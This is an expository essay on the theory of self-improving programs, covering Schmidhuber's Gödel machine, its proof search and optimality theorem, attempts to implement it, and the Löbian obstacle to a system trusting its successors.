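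The best immediate change may not be the best overall, even when gains simply add up. Golovin and Krause show that choosing items one at a time, after seeing the results of earlier choices, is a hard problem to approximate even if the score is a sum of separate, uncertain amounts, one per item. A choice can then be valuable for what it reveals. For instance, a change that records errors in more detail may add nothing to a program's score but show which of a hundred other changes is worth making. A program that ranks changes by their expected gain in score would put it last.

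### Stopping a computation too early

Researchers studied a very similar problem in game-playing programs long before coding agents existed. Before each move, the program can either examine more continuations of the game or stop and play. Examining a continuation takes time and helps only if it leads to a better move.

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald valued each step of computation as if it were the last one before the move. This single-step assumption, as they called it, resembles looking one change ahead. They showed that it does not hold in general. Even so, their Othello program soundly beat a standard search method that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

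*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) analyses when the single-step assumption causes mistakes. In its model, a program chooses among several actions and can first simulate any of them, but each simulation lowers its final score by a fixed amount. A program that makes the assumption tends to stop simulating too early, because it often takes more than one result to change which action looks best.

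A small case of their model shows the problem. Suppose one action is worth exactly 0.7. Another is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its chance of success is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Before any simulations, the uncertain action's expected value is 0.5. One successful simulation raises it to 2/3, still less than 0.7. A single simulation therefore cannot change the choice, so a program that looks only one step ahead runs none.

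However, two successes in a row raise the expected worth to 0.75. The chance of this is one in three, so a plan to simulate once, and again only after a success, has an expected benefit of about 0.017. The plan takes 1.5 simulations on average, so if each costs 0.001, the expected benefit is about eleven times the expected cost. Like change C, the first simulation is worthwhile only because of what may follow it.

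Hay and colleagues prove that the single-step assumption can make a program stop simulating too early, but never too late. If running one more simulation and then stopping is better than stopping now, the best plan must also include another simulation. They also give a condition under which stopping is correct, which is that the single-step calculation favors stopping now and in every situation that further simulations could lead to. The case above doesn't meet this condition, because after one success the calculation would favor another simulation.

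A simulation takes a little time but leaves every action available, while a system that rewrites its own code can delete its search or block later changes. Looking only one change ahead can therefore lead the system to accept harmful rewrites as well as reject useful ones.

Hay and colleagues propose a partial remedy, a "blinkered" policy that considers any number of further simulations, provided they are all of the same action. This works when simulating one action reveals nothing about the others, and the calculation then grows only in proportion to the number of actions. In tests with 25 actions, the blinkered policy did significantly better than every alternative across a wide range of simulation costs. The single-step policy soon stopped improving because no single simulation could change its choice. A self-modifying system might similarly consider sequences of changes to one component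 at a time. It would find C and D only if both belonged to the same component.

The exact measure takes the whole future into account. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it as the expected improvement from performing one computation and continuing optimally afterwards, minus the cost of the computations. This corresponds to the value-to-go in the Bellman equation and is just as hard to calculate. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that a program that reasons perfectly about its own reasoning may often do worse than one that does not reason about it at all, because it uses more resources to reach the same decision. A program that does a limited amount of this reasoning can outperform both, and even the single-step approach has outperformed programs that did not evaluate their computations.

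## The Gödel machine's rule and its global optimality theorem

To follow the Bellman equation, a program has to estimate the value of every available change, and of waiting. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber named after the logician Kurt Gödel, only has to compare one candidate rewrite with carrying on as before and prove which has the higher expected utility. The proof need not contain either value.

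### The parts of the machine

The Gödel machine is an ordinary computer with a program that Schmidhuber calls $p$. The computer runs only once, over a series of numbered time steps. Its memory holds $p$, a clock, the latest input from the environment and the latest output, which might steer a robot. At launch, $p$ contains two subprograms that share the computing time.

The initial problem solver interacts with the environment. It can be any existing method, such as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from rewards by trial and error. It doesn't have to be good, since the machine can replace it later.

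The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. The candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, is a program that, when run, can overwrite any part of $p$, including the solver, the axioms and the proof searcher. It cannot overwrite only the parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the input.

A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference. The designers supply the axioms at launch:

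| Subject of the axioms | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory | The pointer to the next instruction goes up by 1 unless a certain bit signals a jump |
| Rewards and costs | The value of inputs, and the price of computing and acting | Total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | The environment is an unknown computer program, and hard-to-compute environments are unlikely |
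| Uncertainty and arithmetic | Standard rules of probability, arithmetic and text handling | The usual axioms of probability theory |
| Initial state | The contents of the memory at launch, including $p$ | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 at launch |
| Utility | The quantity to maximise | Expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life |

Because of the axioms about the initial state, $p$ contains a complete description of itself. Schmidhuber points out that this is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own source code.

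### How the search for proofs works

Schmidhuber's searcher tests "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs, instead of listing all possible proofs in order of length. The time needed to list proofs grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but a short technique can produce a very long proof.

A technique can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions. One adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier theorems. If the rule doesn't fit those theorems, the searcher stops the technique. These instructions can't add an invalid step to a proof, so the machine doesn't need to check finished proofs separately.

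Another instruction reads part of the memory and adds the contents to the proof as a theorem with a time stamp. This lets the machine use its inputs as premises. The machine can also run a piece of code and read the output, which is sometimes faster than deducing the output. Reading takes time, so in one of Schmidhuber's examples, a reading that starts at step 7,770,000 yields a theorem about step 7,775,555. The instruction first checks whether the contents would change while being read, as the reading procedure's own working memory would, and adds no theorem if so.

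The searcher divides its time among techniques according to probabilities that the designers assign. Longer techniques usually get lower probabilities. In phase $i$ of the search, it runs each technique $w$ whose probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps, then undoes its effects on working memory before running the next. A technique with probability 1/8 therefore gets up to 1 step in phase 3, 2 steps in phase 4 and 128 steps in phase 10.

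Schmidhuber proves that if any technique needs $f(k)$ steps to prove something of difficulty $k$, this method needs at most a constant multiple of $f(k)$. The multiple is roughly $1/P(w)$, which can be enormous. If the programming language has ten equally likely instructions and the technique is twenty instructions long, $P(w)$ is $10^{-20}$ and the search takes on the order of $10^{20}$ times as long as the technique alone. Schmidhuber expects the machine to shrink such factors by rewriting its searcher, but the machine has to find the first rewrite with the original searcher.

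### The target theorem and the switch

A technique that has proposed a switchprog can call an instruction named *check*, which tests whether the last theorem in the proof is a target theorem:

$$u\left[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\right] \;>\; u\left[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\right]$$

- $t_1$ is a time step in the near future, and $s(t_1)$ and $Env(t_1)$ are the states of the machine and its environment at that step.
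- *switchbit* is a single bit of memory. At 1, the machine runs switchprog. At 0, which is its value at launch, the machine carries on with $p$.
- The sign $\oplus$ means "the same state, but with the bit set as shown".
- $u$ is the value-to-go, according to the machine's present utility function.

In words, switching at step $t_1$ has a higher expected utility than not switching at step $t_1$.

The theorem refers to a future step because matching a finished proof to the machine's actual state takes time. *Check* first calculates whether it can still set the bit before $t_1$. If it can't, the proof is too late and the search continues. Otherwise it sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and starts switchprog. No other instruction can set the bit or start a switchprog.

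The right-hand side of the theorem makes the rule global. If the bit stays at 0, the machine continues to run $p$, which includes the proof searcher, so it keeps searching for rewrites. The value-to-go on the right therefore includes the gain from every rewrite that the machine might find and install later, weighted by its probability and reduced by the time it takes to find. A system that looks only one change ahead would instead put the value of running $p$ with no further changes on the right.

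In the earlier example, change A is worth 3 units per period but deletes the search for change B, which is worth 6. With ten periods left, adopting A yields 30 units and continuing to search yields 50, so the theorem needed to adopt A is false. With three periods left, the values are 9 and 8, so the theorem is true.

The left-hand side includes later changes too. If A leaves the search intact and B still works afterwards, the left side is 54 and the right side is 50 over ten periods. The theorem is then true for A, and the machine can install B when B arrives.

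### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem (Theorem 4.1) applies to any utility function that the formal language can express. It assumes that the axiom system is consistent, meaning that the system never proves both a statement and its negation. Under these conditions, every rewrite that the machine makes after proving a target theorem is globally optimal in the sense that starting the present switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

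The proof is short. At step $t_1$, the machine either runs the present switchprog or keeps searching. The second option includes every switchprog that the searcher could produce later, possibly infinitely many. If waiting for one of them were at least as good as switching now, the target theorem would be false, and according to Schmidhuber, a consistent system could not have proved it. Since the machine did prove it, switching now is better.

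The global optimality theorem follows mostly from how the target theorem is defined. Not switching includes searching for other rewrites, so "better than not switching" also means "better than waiting for another rewrite". The result is still useful because it shows that the machine takes alternatives into account, even though it appears to judge each candidate in isolation. The proof of a target theorem must also cover whatever the new version will do, including its own rewrites, which raises the separate problem of whether later versions can be trusted.

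### When "at least as good" is enough

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. The machine then rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the rewrite won't make things worse. Under the corresponding optimality theorem, switching now has at least as high a utility as waiting.

The two versions differ when the options tie. Suppose A deletes the search and B would arrive only after six periods. Waiting yields 6 units over those six periods and 24 over the remaining four, for a total of 30, the same as A yields. The machine can accept A under the relaxed rule but not under the strict one.

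Schmidhuber uses the relaxed version in his example of the hungry agent who has half an hour to reach the supermarket. He doesn't explain why, but the reason may be the timing. If the agent keeps searching at eight o'clock, it may find the same rewrite a minute later and still reach the shop in time. Leaving at eight is then no better than leaving a minute later, so the strict theorem is false at eight. To satisfy it, the agent would have to prove that waiting puts dinner at risk, or plan to leave so late that any further delay would. Under the relaxed version, it can leave at eight if it can prove that doing so is no worse than waiting.

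The relaxed rule also permits pointless changes. A machine that receives its only reward at a deadline and has time to spare may make any number of rewrites that don't affect the result.

### Optimal for a particular searcher

Theorem 4.1 compares a rewrite only with what this machine's proof searcher would find later, so it excludes better rewrites that the searcher would never find or would find too late. Schmidhuber acknowledges this, writing that the theorem expresses optimality "with respect to whichever initial proof searcher we choose".

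A rewrite therefore qualifies more easily when the searcher is poor. In the example of change A, again with ten periods left, if the search finds B after $d$ periods, waiting for B yields $d + 6(10 - d)$, or $60 - 5d$. Making change A is a mistake if the search takes two periods, but it is globally optimal if the search takes seven, because waiting then yields only 25 units. The environment, the program's other abilities and the two changes are the same in both cases.

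Schmidhuber sometimes describes the result more strongly than the theorem supports. In his Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, he says the proof implies that there are no better alternative rewrites. But in the example, B is better than A even if the slow searcher can't reach B in time.

In fairness to the theorem, no rule can accept a change that the search never produces. The machine can also improve its searcher, so a poor start need not be permanent, but the poor searcher has to find that improvement itself. Orseau and Ring's standard doesn't depend on the searcher, because it compares all programs of a given length at launch. A Gödel machine could satisfy Theorem 4.1 at every rewrite and still receive far less reward than the best program of its length.

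### Whether the axioms are true

Consistency is too weak an assumption for Schmidhuber's conclusion, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. Suppose an axiom gives the reward for pressing a lever as 3 units, but the lever is broken. The axioms don't contradict each other, and the machine can prove from them that it should rewrite itself to press the lever forever.

In his proof, Schmidhuber reasons that if the target theorem were false, the system could not have proved it. This step requires the system to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

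In simple cases, where the machine's lifetime is finite and the axioms determine exactly how the environment behaves, a long enough calculation would show which side of the target theorem is larger. A consistent system that can carry out this calculation can't prove the wrong answer, because it could also prove the right one and would then be inconsistent. However, if the real environment differs from the one the axioms describe, the rewrite may still be harmful.

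A false axiom can also lead to a contradiction later. Suppose the axioms imply that the next input must be 1, but the machine reads a 0 and adds this observation to its proof. The system is now inconsistent. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove a target theorem for any switchprog, however destructive.

Schmidhuber's answer is to use probabilities. If a forecast gives one input a 99% chance, observing a different input doesn't contradict it. The designers can also make weak assumptions about the environment, such as assuming only that it follows some computable probability distribution. Weak assumptions are more likely to be true, but the machine can prove less from them. If a proof has to hold for every distribution the axioms allow, allowing more distributions can only reduce the number of rewrites that qualify.

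Physical hardware makes errors too, and Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine should treat every theorem as true only with some probability. He calls this extension straightforward but does not restate Theorem 4.1 for it. Such a machine would have to weigh the chance that its proof is wrong against the benefit of the rewrite, which the original rule does not require.

### Useful changes that the machine cannot prove

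Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. The statement that a certain rewrite is useful may be one of these. The machine does not make such rewrites, or those whose usefulness would take too much time or memory to prove.

Two later theorems seem to make the problem worse. Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them, another is much faster on all but finitely many inputs. Schmidhuber (2009) mentions both theorems in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* in connection with environments where the machine can never prove a target theorem.

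He considers neither a serious objection. He concedes that, on a strict reading of Rice's theorem, only trivial improvements might be provably useful. But he notes that many published theorems about learning algorithms are trivial by that standard, and researchers still find them informative. Rice's theorem also concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a Gödel machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime.

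This answer is convincing within its scope. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but programmers regularly prove that one particular program is correct or faster than another. The limit on inputs also makes Blum's theorem less relevant, since the faster program may be faster only on inputs larger than any the machine will receive.

Schmidhuber also claims that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either. This is less convincing, because people often adopt useful methods without such a proof. For instance, much of the encryption used on the internet relies on the unproven assumption that certain calculations, such as factoring very large numbers, are hard.

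A Gödel machine can use evidence from experience, because its target theorem concerns expected utility and it can add its observations as premises. With enough observations and suitable axioms about the environment, it may prove that a sensor is probably faulty. Unproven mathematical claims are harder to handle, because standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, even if no one has proved it. The theory therefore doesn't supply a figure such as 95% for a claim that is merely likely. If the designers added the hardness of factoring as an axiom, the machine could use encryption that depends on it, but its proofs would be only as reliable as that guess.

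### Whether the first rewrite ever comes

To prove a target theorem, the machine has to show that the value of continuing to search is below some limit. The proof cannot use what the search would find, because getting those results would require continuing to search. A better searcher makes the proof harder because it raises the value of continuing.

The proof is easy in Schmidhuber's lever example, where the machine should break off a long, unrewarded preparation and start pressing a lever. Suppose that $n$ steps remain, each press earns 1 unit, no step can earn more, and any rewrite takes at least one step to install. A rewrite that takes one step to install and then presses the lever on every remaining step earns $n - 1$ units. Any later rewrite earns at most $n - 2$, because it starts at least one step later. Finishing the preparation earns even less, because it has many steps left. The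 machine can prove that it should switch without predicting anything about its search, because the maximum reward per step limits what any alternative can earn.

A different argument works for a rewrite that leaves the search in place, such as the one that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The new version tests the same techniques in the same order, only sooner. Without identifying any future rewrites, a proof could show that the new version would find each one the old version would have found, but earlier. It would still need to show that finding rewrites sooner does no harm and that the gain makes up for the time spent installing the new version.

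The first rewrite therefore doesn't have to be the last. But a rewrite that deletes or replaces the searcher has to be better than what the machine could expect from letting the old searcher continue. If such a rewrite comes first, its expected result must already be close to the best the machine could expect to reach.

In richer environments, both arguments may fail. There may be no known maximum reward, the best strategy may be uncomputable, or the axioms may be too weak to prove that a strategy is good enough. Even a small uncertainty can prevent a proof. In the earlier case where B might never arrive and A stayed available, taking A at once was better only if the chance of finding B was below 1 in 6. The machine would have to prove that the chance is that low, and the fact that it hasn't found B yet doesn't prove this.

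Theorem 4.1 covers only the rewrites that a Gödel machine makes, so it doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever make one. Schmidhuber replies that people usually don't know in advance whether they can improve a given program in a provably good way, and that a Gödel machine can investigate this by itself. To critics who doubt that computers can find difficult proofs, he points out that important results, such as the four colour theorem, already depend heavily on automated proof search. He also suggests giving the machine useful theorems as extra axioms so that it doesn't have to prove them, but he doesn't specify which ones.

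### Keeping the searcher fixed

A simpler design avoids part of the difficulty. An outer program that never modifies itself searches for proofs, while a separate inner program acts in the world. If the outer program proves that another inner program has higher expected utility than the current one, it switches to that program and keeps searching. If it proves that the current inner program is optimal, it stops searching.

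The outer program can compare two inner programs as if each would run unchanged from then on. Its proofs don't need to bound the value of future search, so it should find many easy improvements that a Gödel machine could not justify as quickly. Ignoring later changes is much less harmful here because replacing the inner program doesn't slow down or delete the outer search, and the outer program can later replace the new inner program as a whole.

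The inner program can still cause a loss that no replacement can undo, such as using up a resource that a later version needs or damaging the computer that runs the outer program. To rule this out, the outer program would have to reason about its own hardware and future, which brings back some of the original difficulty.

Schmidhuber objects to fixed searchers because they can never reduce their own inefficiency. He makes this criticism of Hutter's methods, whose constant slowdowns he says are typically far more than a factor of $10^{1000}$. A Gödel machine can in principle remove such factors, but its own initial searcher is also inefficient. If that searcher would take a century to find its first useful rewrite, a fixed searcher of the same quality could spend the century looking for a better inner program, including one that improves itself. After finding such a program, the fixed searcher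 slows it down only by taking a share of the computing time. With an equal split, the slowdown is at most a factor of two.

The Gödel machine still has an advantage over the fixed searcher when it can easily prove that a faster searcher is worthwhile before it can prove anything about a better solver. It could then speed up all later searching, while the fixed searcher would have to continue at its original speed until it found a good inner program.

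### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, worked with Schmidhuber on turning the design into a working system. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, a short paper in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), describes their approach. They developed a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and a programming language in which code can inspect and change itself. They then used this language to write the solver, the searcher and a scheduler that switches between the two.

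They also rewrote the target theorem in terms of continuations. A continuation is an explicit description of what a program will do next, and the machine fills in the details as it goes along. The new theorem compares two of them:

$$u_{\bar{s}}\left(s, \{\text{wait until}(t);\; switchprog()\}\right) \;>\; u_{\bar{s}}\left(s, \{scheduler()\}\right)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the machine's present state, which supplies the utility function, and $s$ is an expected future state before time $t$. On the left side of the formula, the machine waits until $t$ and runs switchprog. On the right, it runs the scheduler, which runs both the solver and the searcher. This formula includes further search explicitly, whereas the original theorem refers to it only indirectly, through a bit that stays at 0. The formula also no longer needs the machine's lifetime $T$, because life ends when the continuation has nothing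 left to execute.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber suggest two ways to use the formula. The machine can derive theorems from its axioms until one matches the formula, or it can start with a plausible rewrite, such as a standard compiler optimization. In the second case, it copies its state and runs both continuations on the copy until it can tell which side of the formula is larger or until time $t$ passes. This is practical only if the answer becomes clear early. Schmidhuber noted in his original paper that testing a behaviour over a whole lifetime would use up the lifetime, which is why he wanted proofs.

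The researchers argue that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless. Before the first rewrite, the searcher uses only a fixed share of the processing time, say 50%, and a computer twice as fast makes up for the lost time. This argument assumes that someone supplies the faster computer, and it covers only the period before the first rewrite. After that, the outcome depends on the axioms and the utility function, and the researchers warn that a badly chosen utility function would lead the machine towards a poor program.

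The pair continued the work in *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, a chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). The chapter covers the theory of systems that can inspect themselves, and a design for one based on nested interpreters, each written in the language it interprets. In their 2011 paper, they had pointed out that running the scheduler inside two such interpreters would give a program full access to itself, though inefficiently.

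Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink about the results in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. By then Steunebrink had a system called Sleight, in which running code could read and change its own source code, its variables and the record of which procedures were in progress. On an average desktop computer, a program in Sleight had about 50 million opportunities per second to stop and inspect itself. A program could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine.

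Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved, but the Gödel machine itself was still "ongoing work". He was trying to describe the system's basic operations formally within a program that the system runs, as the hardware axioms require. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would cope, because they usually assume that what they reason about does not change while they run. A Gödel machine's prover must reason about a running program that has limited resources and includes the prover itself. He did not report any rewrite that the system had proved useful and then made.

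He was not very optimistic that researchers could simply write a Gödel machine, start it and wait. He expected self-improving systems to need tests and corrections from people as they developed. He was also working on a different design that grows from a small initial program.

No one appears to have completed a full Gödel machine since, and the encyclopedia article *Gödel machine* states that no full implementation exists. In *Godel Machines*, a commentary he wrote as a doctoral student in Toronto, Michael Zhang judged a practical version to be some way off. He regards the proof searcher as the crucial difficulty, since the solver is only a starting point, and writes that assuming a searcher able to work out the expected utility of rewrites "almost feels like cheating". He argues that if a Gödel machine would amount to general artificial intelligence, building one must be at least as hard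 as building general artificial intelligence. He suggests that researchers who can't build the searcher try approximations.

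## Whether a system can trust its later versions

If a rewrite keeps the proof searcher, its value depends on the rewrites that the new version will make. Schmidhuber claims that a Gödel machine needs no separate proofs about those later rewrites. A target theorem states that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, and he says any proof of such a theorem also proves that the change is good for all the later self-changes it affects. The system's "meta-levels", such as improving the improver and improving whatever improves the improver, then collapse into one.

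The claim follows from the definition of value-to-go, which counts everything up to the end of the machine's life. But it covers only what a proof would establish, not whether the machine can find one. The machine could try to predict every rewrite the new version will make, but then it would have to do the new version's reasoning itself. Alternatively, it could argue in general that the new version's rewrites will be useful, because the new version will make a rewrite only after proving it useful, and whatever it proves is true. The machine can check the first premise by reading the new version's code, but the second is much harder to establish.

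### A successor of the same design

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, set out this argument formally. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Their model simplifies Orseau and Ring's, in which the agent is part of its environment. The agent makes one observation and chooses one action, which covers everything it does next, including any change to its code. It has three parts:

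- The fallback policy gives a default action for each observation. It can be as simple as doing nothing.
- The suggester is an intelligent program that the designers do not fully trust. It proposes another action, together with a proof that this action has at least as high an expected utility as the default.
- The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default.

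This agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is, as long as everything its formal theory proves is true. Its designers built it for this reason. Fallenstein and Soares ask whether the agent can use the same reasoning to approve a successor.

Suppose the suggested action $a$ installs a new version with its own suggester, verifier and fallback policy. The expected utility of doing so is

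$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\,EU'_{*} + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\,EU'(o', \pi'(o'))$$

Here $o$ is the present observation, $o'$ is the next one and $\pi'(o')$ is what the new version does in response. $P'$ gives the probability of each next observation. The star stands for cases where the model breaks down, for instance because something interferes with the computer, and $EU'_{*}$ is the expected utility in those cases. The argument for installing the new version then has four steps:

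1. If the new version always used its fallback policy, the result would be at least as good as the old version's default action.
2. The new version departs from its fallback policy only when its verifier has accepted a proof that another action is at least as good.
3. If the new version's theory proves that an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.
4. The new version therefore does at least as well as its own fallback policy, and so at least as well as the old version's default.

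The conclusion is the theorem that the old version's verifier requires. Step 1 is an assumption about the environment and the new fallback policy, and step 2 follows from the new version's code. Step 3 assumes that what the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same theory, the theory has to prove its own soundness, at least for statements of this kind.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 what happens when a theory proves such a thing. Let $\Box p$ mean that the theory can prove the statement $p$. In symbols, his theorem is

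$$\Box(\Box p \to p) \to \Box p$$

A theory that can prove "if $p$ is provable, then $p$ is true" can also prove $p$. This holds for any theory, consistent or not, that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates the theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about prime numbers. If a theory could prove the seemingly harmless claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, the theory could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

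The proof uses a self-referential sentence $L$, which is "if $L$ is provable, then $p$". If the theory proves $L$, it can also prove that $L$ is provable, by checking the proof, and the two together give $p$. This reasoning can be carried out inside the theory, so the theory proves "if $L$ is provable, then $p$ is provable". If the theory also proves "if $p$ is provable, then $p$", combining the two gives "if $L$ is provable, then $p$", which is $L$ itself. The theory therefore proves $L$, and $p$ follows as before.

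Step 3 of the successor argument needs the statement "if this action is provably at least as good as the fallback, then it is at least as good" for every possible action. If the theory proves all of these statements about itself, then by Löb's theorem it also proves that every action is at least as good as the fallback. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the fallback would then be the worst of all possible policies. The agent could justify any action, including wiping its own memory.

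If the theory proves that it is sound for every statement, it is inconsistent. When $p$ is "0 = 1", soundness implies that the theory never proves 0 = 1, so the theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

A consistent theory therefore cannot prove step 3 for itself, so an agent that relies on the theory cannot use this argument to approve a successor. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. It arises even if the theory is sound and the successor would never make a mistake. The theory can prove "if $p$ is provable, then $p$" only for statements it can already prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a proof system being unable to trust itself except when it already knows the answer.

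Replacing proof with another notion does not automatically help. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) notes that Löb's theorem also holds when the box stands for knowledge, if the logic of knowledge meets certain conditions. A logic that avoids the theorem must give up at least one of those conditions.

A real machine can find only proofs of limited length, so a system needs to trust only those proofs from its successor. For any one statement and any fixed limit, a theory can prove that a proof within the limit would be correct. Checking every proof up to that length shows either that one of them proves the statement or that none does. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with the limit, so this check is no easier than carrying out the successor's whole search in advance.

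The problem returns when a single argument covers every limit on proof length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states the bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Andrew Critch proved. The theorem concerns a family of statements $\varphi[k]$, one for each limit $k$. If the theory can prove that, for all large $k$, $\varphi[k]$ is true whenever it has a proof of length at most $k$, then $\varphi[k]$ has such a proof for every sufficiently large $k$.

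The same effect can be useful. A program might cooperate with another only if it finds a short enough proof that the other will cooperate. When two copies of this program meet, each one's decision seems to depend on the other's, but the bounded theorem guarantees that they find the proof and cooperate. This is sound because finding the proof causes the cooperation, whereas proving that a rewrite is useful does not make it useful.

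### The button that never gets pressed

Fallenstein and Soares show that if an agent could trust its successors without restriction, it might never do what it was built to do. In their example, the agent's goal is for someone to press a button at any time. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step.

The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that not pressing is still fine. It concludes that the button eventually gets pressed in both cases, so it can safely do nothing now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. This is called the procrastination paradox.

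In the formal version, pressing has utility 1 and is the fallback action. Doing nothing has the utility that the same agent achieves from the next step on. If the agent accepts step 3 for its own theory, it can prove that its next version does at least as well as pressing. Doing nothing now is then provably at least as good as pressing, so the verifier accepts doing nothing.

An agent that uses only ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids the procrastination paradox. It cannot prove that whatever its successor proves is true, so it cannot justify delaying and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares see the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the paradox. Any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

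The informal reasoning depends on delay not lowering the agent's utility. If each delay lowered the utility of pressing the button by 1%, an agent that trusted its next version could conclude only that doing nothing yields at least 0.99, which is less than the 1 it would get by pressing now. A known last step would also help, because the agent would have to press the button by then. But neither change makes it safe to use a theory that proves its own soundness, because such a theory is inconsistent and the agent could still find a proof for any action.

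A Gödel machine can procrastinate even without trusting itself. Suppose it has unlimited time, its present program never presses the button, and the only useful rewrite is to press now. Under the strict target theorem, the machine must prove that pressing now is better than continuing to search. But if it could prove this now, it could also prove it later and press then. Continuing would then be just as good, so the theorem would be false. A sound theory therefore never proves it, and the machine never presses. The relaxed theorem, which requires only that switching is no worse, solves this case because no alternative has a utility above 1. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, however, pressing is the default and waiting is the proposed change, so the "no worse" standard permits the delay.

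### Descending and ascending series of theories

Löb's theorem does not prevent a theory from proving that a weaker theory is sound. Fallenstein and Soares describe a series of theories that uses this fact. $T_0$ is ZFC, $T_1$ is $T_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, $T_2$ adds the same kind of axioms about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can complete step 3 for a successor that uses $T_6$. Proving that all these theories are consistent requires an assumption somewhat stronger than ZFC, namely that a very large infinite set called a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

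The agent can rewrite itself in this way seven times. The version that uses $T_0$ cannot justify another rewrite by the same argument. The designers could start with $T_{1000}$ instead, but the number of rewrites would still be finite. Each rewrite would also leave the system with a weaker theory, so it could prove less than before, even though the rewrite was meant to make it more capable.

It would be better if each theory in an endless series could prove the next one sound. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that limits this. If every theory in such a series includes ordinary arithmetic and proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models, which means they can be true only of number systems that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. A theory like that may prove that the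 agent presses the button at some step, even though the only step that fits is one of the extra numbers and the agent never actually presses it.

The series can work if each theory has to prove only that the next one is right about certain statements. Fallenstein and Soares use Fallenstein's construction of a series of sound theories, each of which proves that the next is right about statements of the form "for every $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$", where a program can check $\psi(\ell)$ for any given number. One example is "for every time $\ell$, the system has not destroyed the world by then". Because the index goes up at each rewrite instead of down, the agent can justify an unlimited number of rewrites.

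"The agent eventually presses the button" does not have this form. If a claim about every time is false, checking some particular time will show that, but no finite number of checks can refute a claim that something will eventually happen. The restriction therefore excludes the kind of trust that leads to endless delay.

Utility seems to fall outside the class as well, since it may depend on an infinite future. Fallenstein and Soares get around this by giving each future step $t$ a weight $\gamma_t$, where the weights have a finite total. They then replace the comparison between action $a$ and the default $\pi_{fb}(o)$ with an equivalent condition that must hold for all numbers $m$ and $n$:

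$$\sum_{t=0}^{m}\gamma_t\,EU(o,a,t) + \sum_{t=m+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t \;\geq\; \sum_{t=0}^{n}\gamma_t\,EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o),t)$$

The left side adds up the action's utility over the first steps and assumes the maximum of 1 for every step after that. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the steps after the third can add at most 1/8 in total. A program can check the condition for any given $m$ and $n$, so the claim has the required form. This works only if the utilities and weights are rational numbers that a program can calculate, and in many environments a program could not calculate the expected utilities exactly.

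### The verdict on the Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares also apply their analysis to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which they describe as an agent whose fallback policy is to remain a Gödel machine. They conclude that it runs into the Löbian obstacle on both sides of the target theorem.

A Gödel machine may evaluate a switch to another Gödel machine with the same theory. It cannot prove that this theory is consistent, so it cannot rely on the general argument that the new version's rewrites will be good. It could accept only successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this restriction undesirable.

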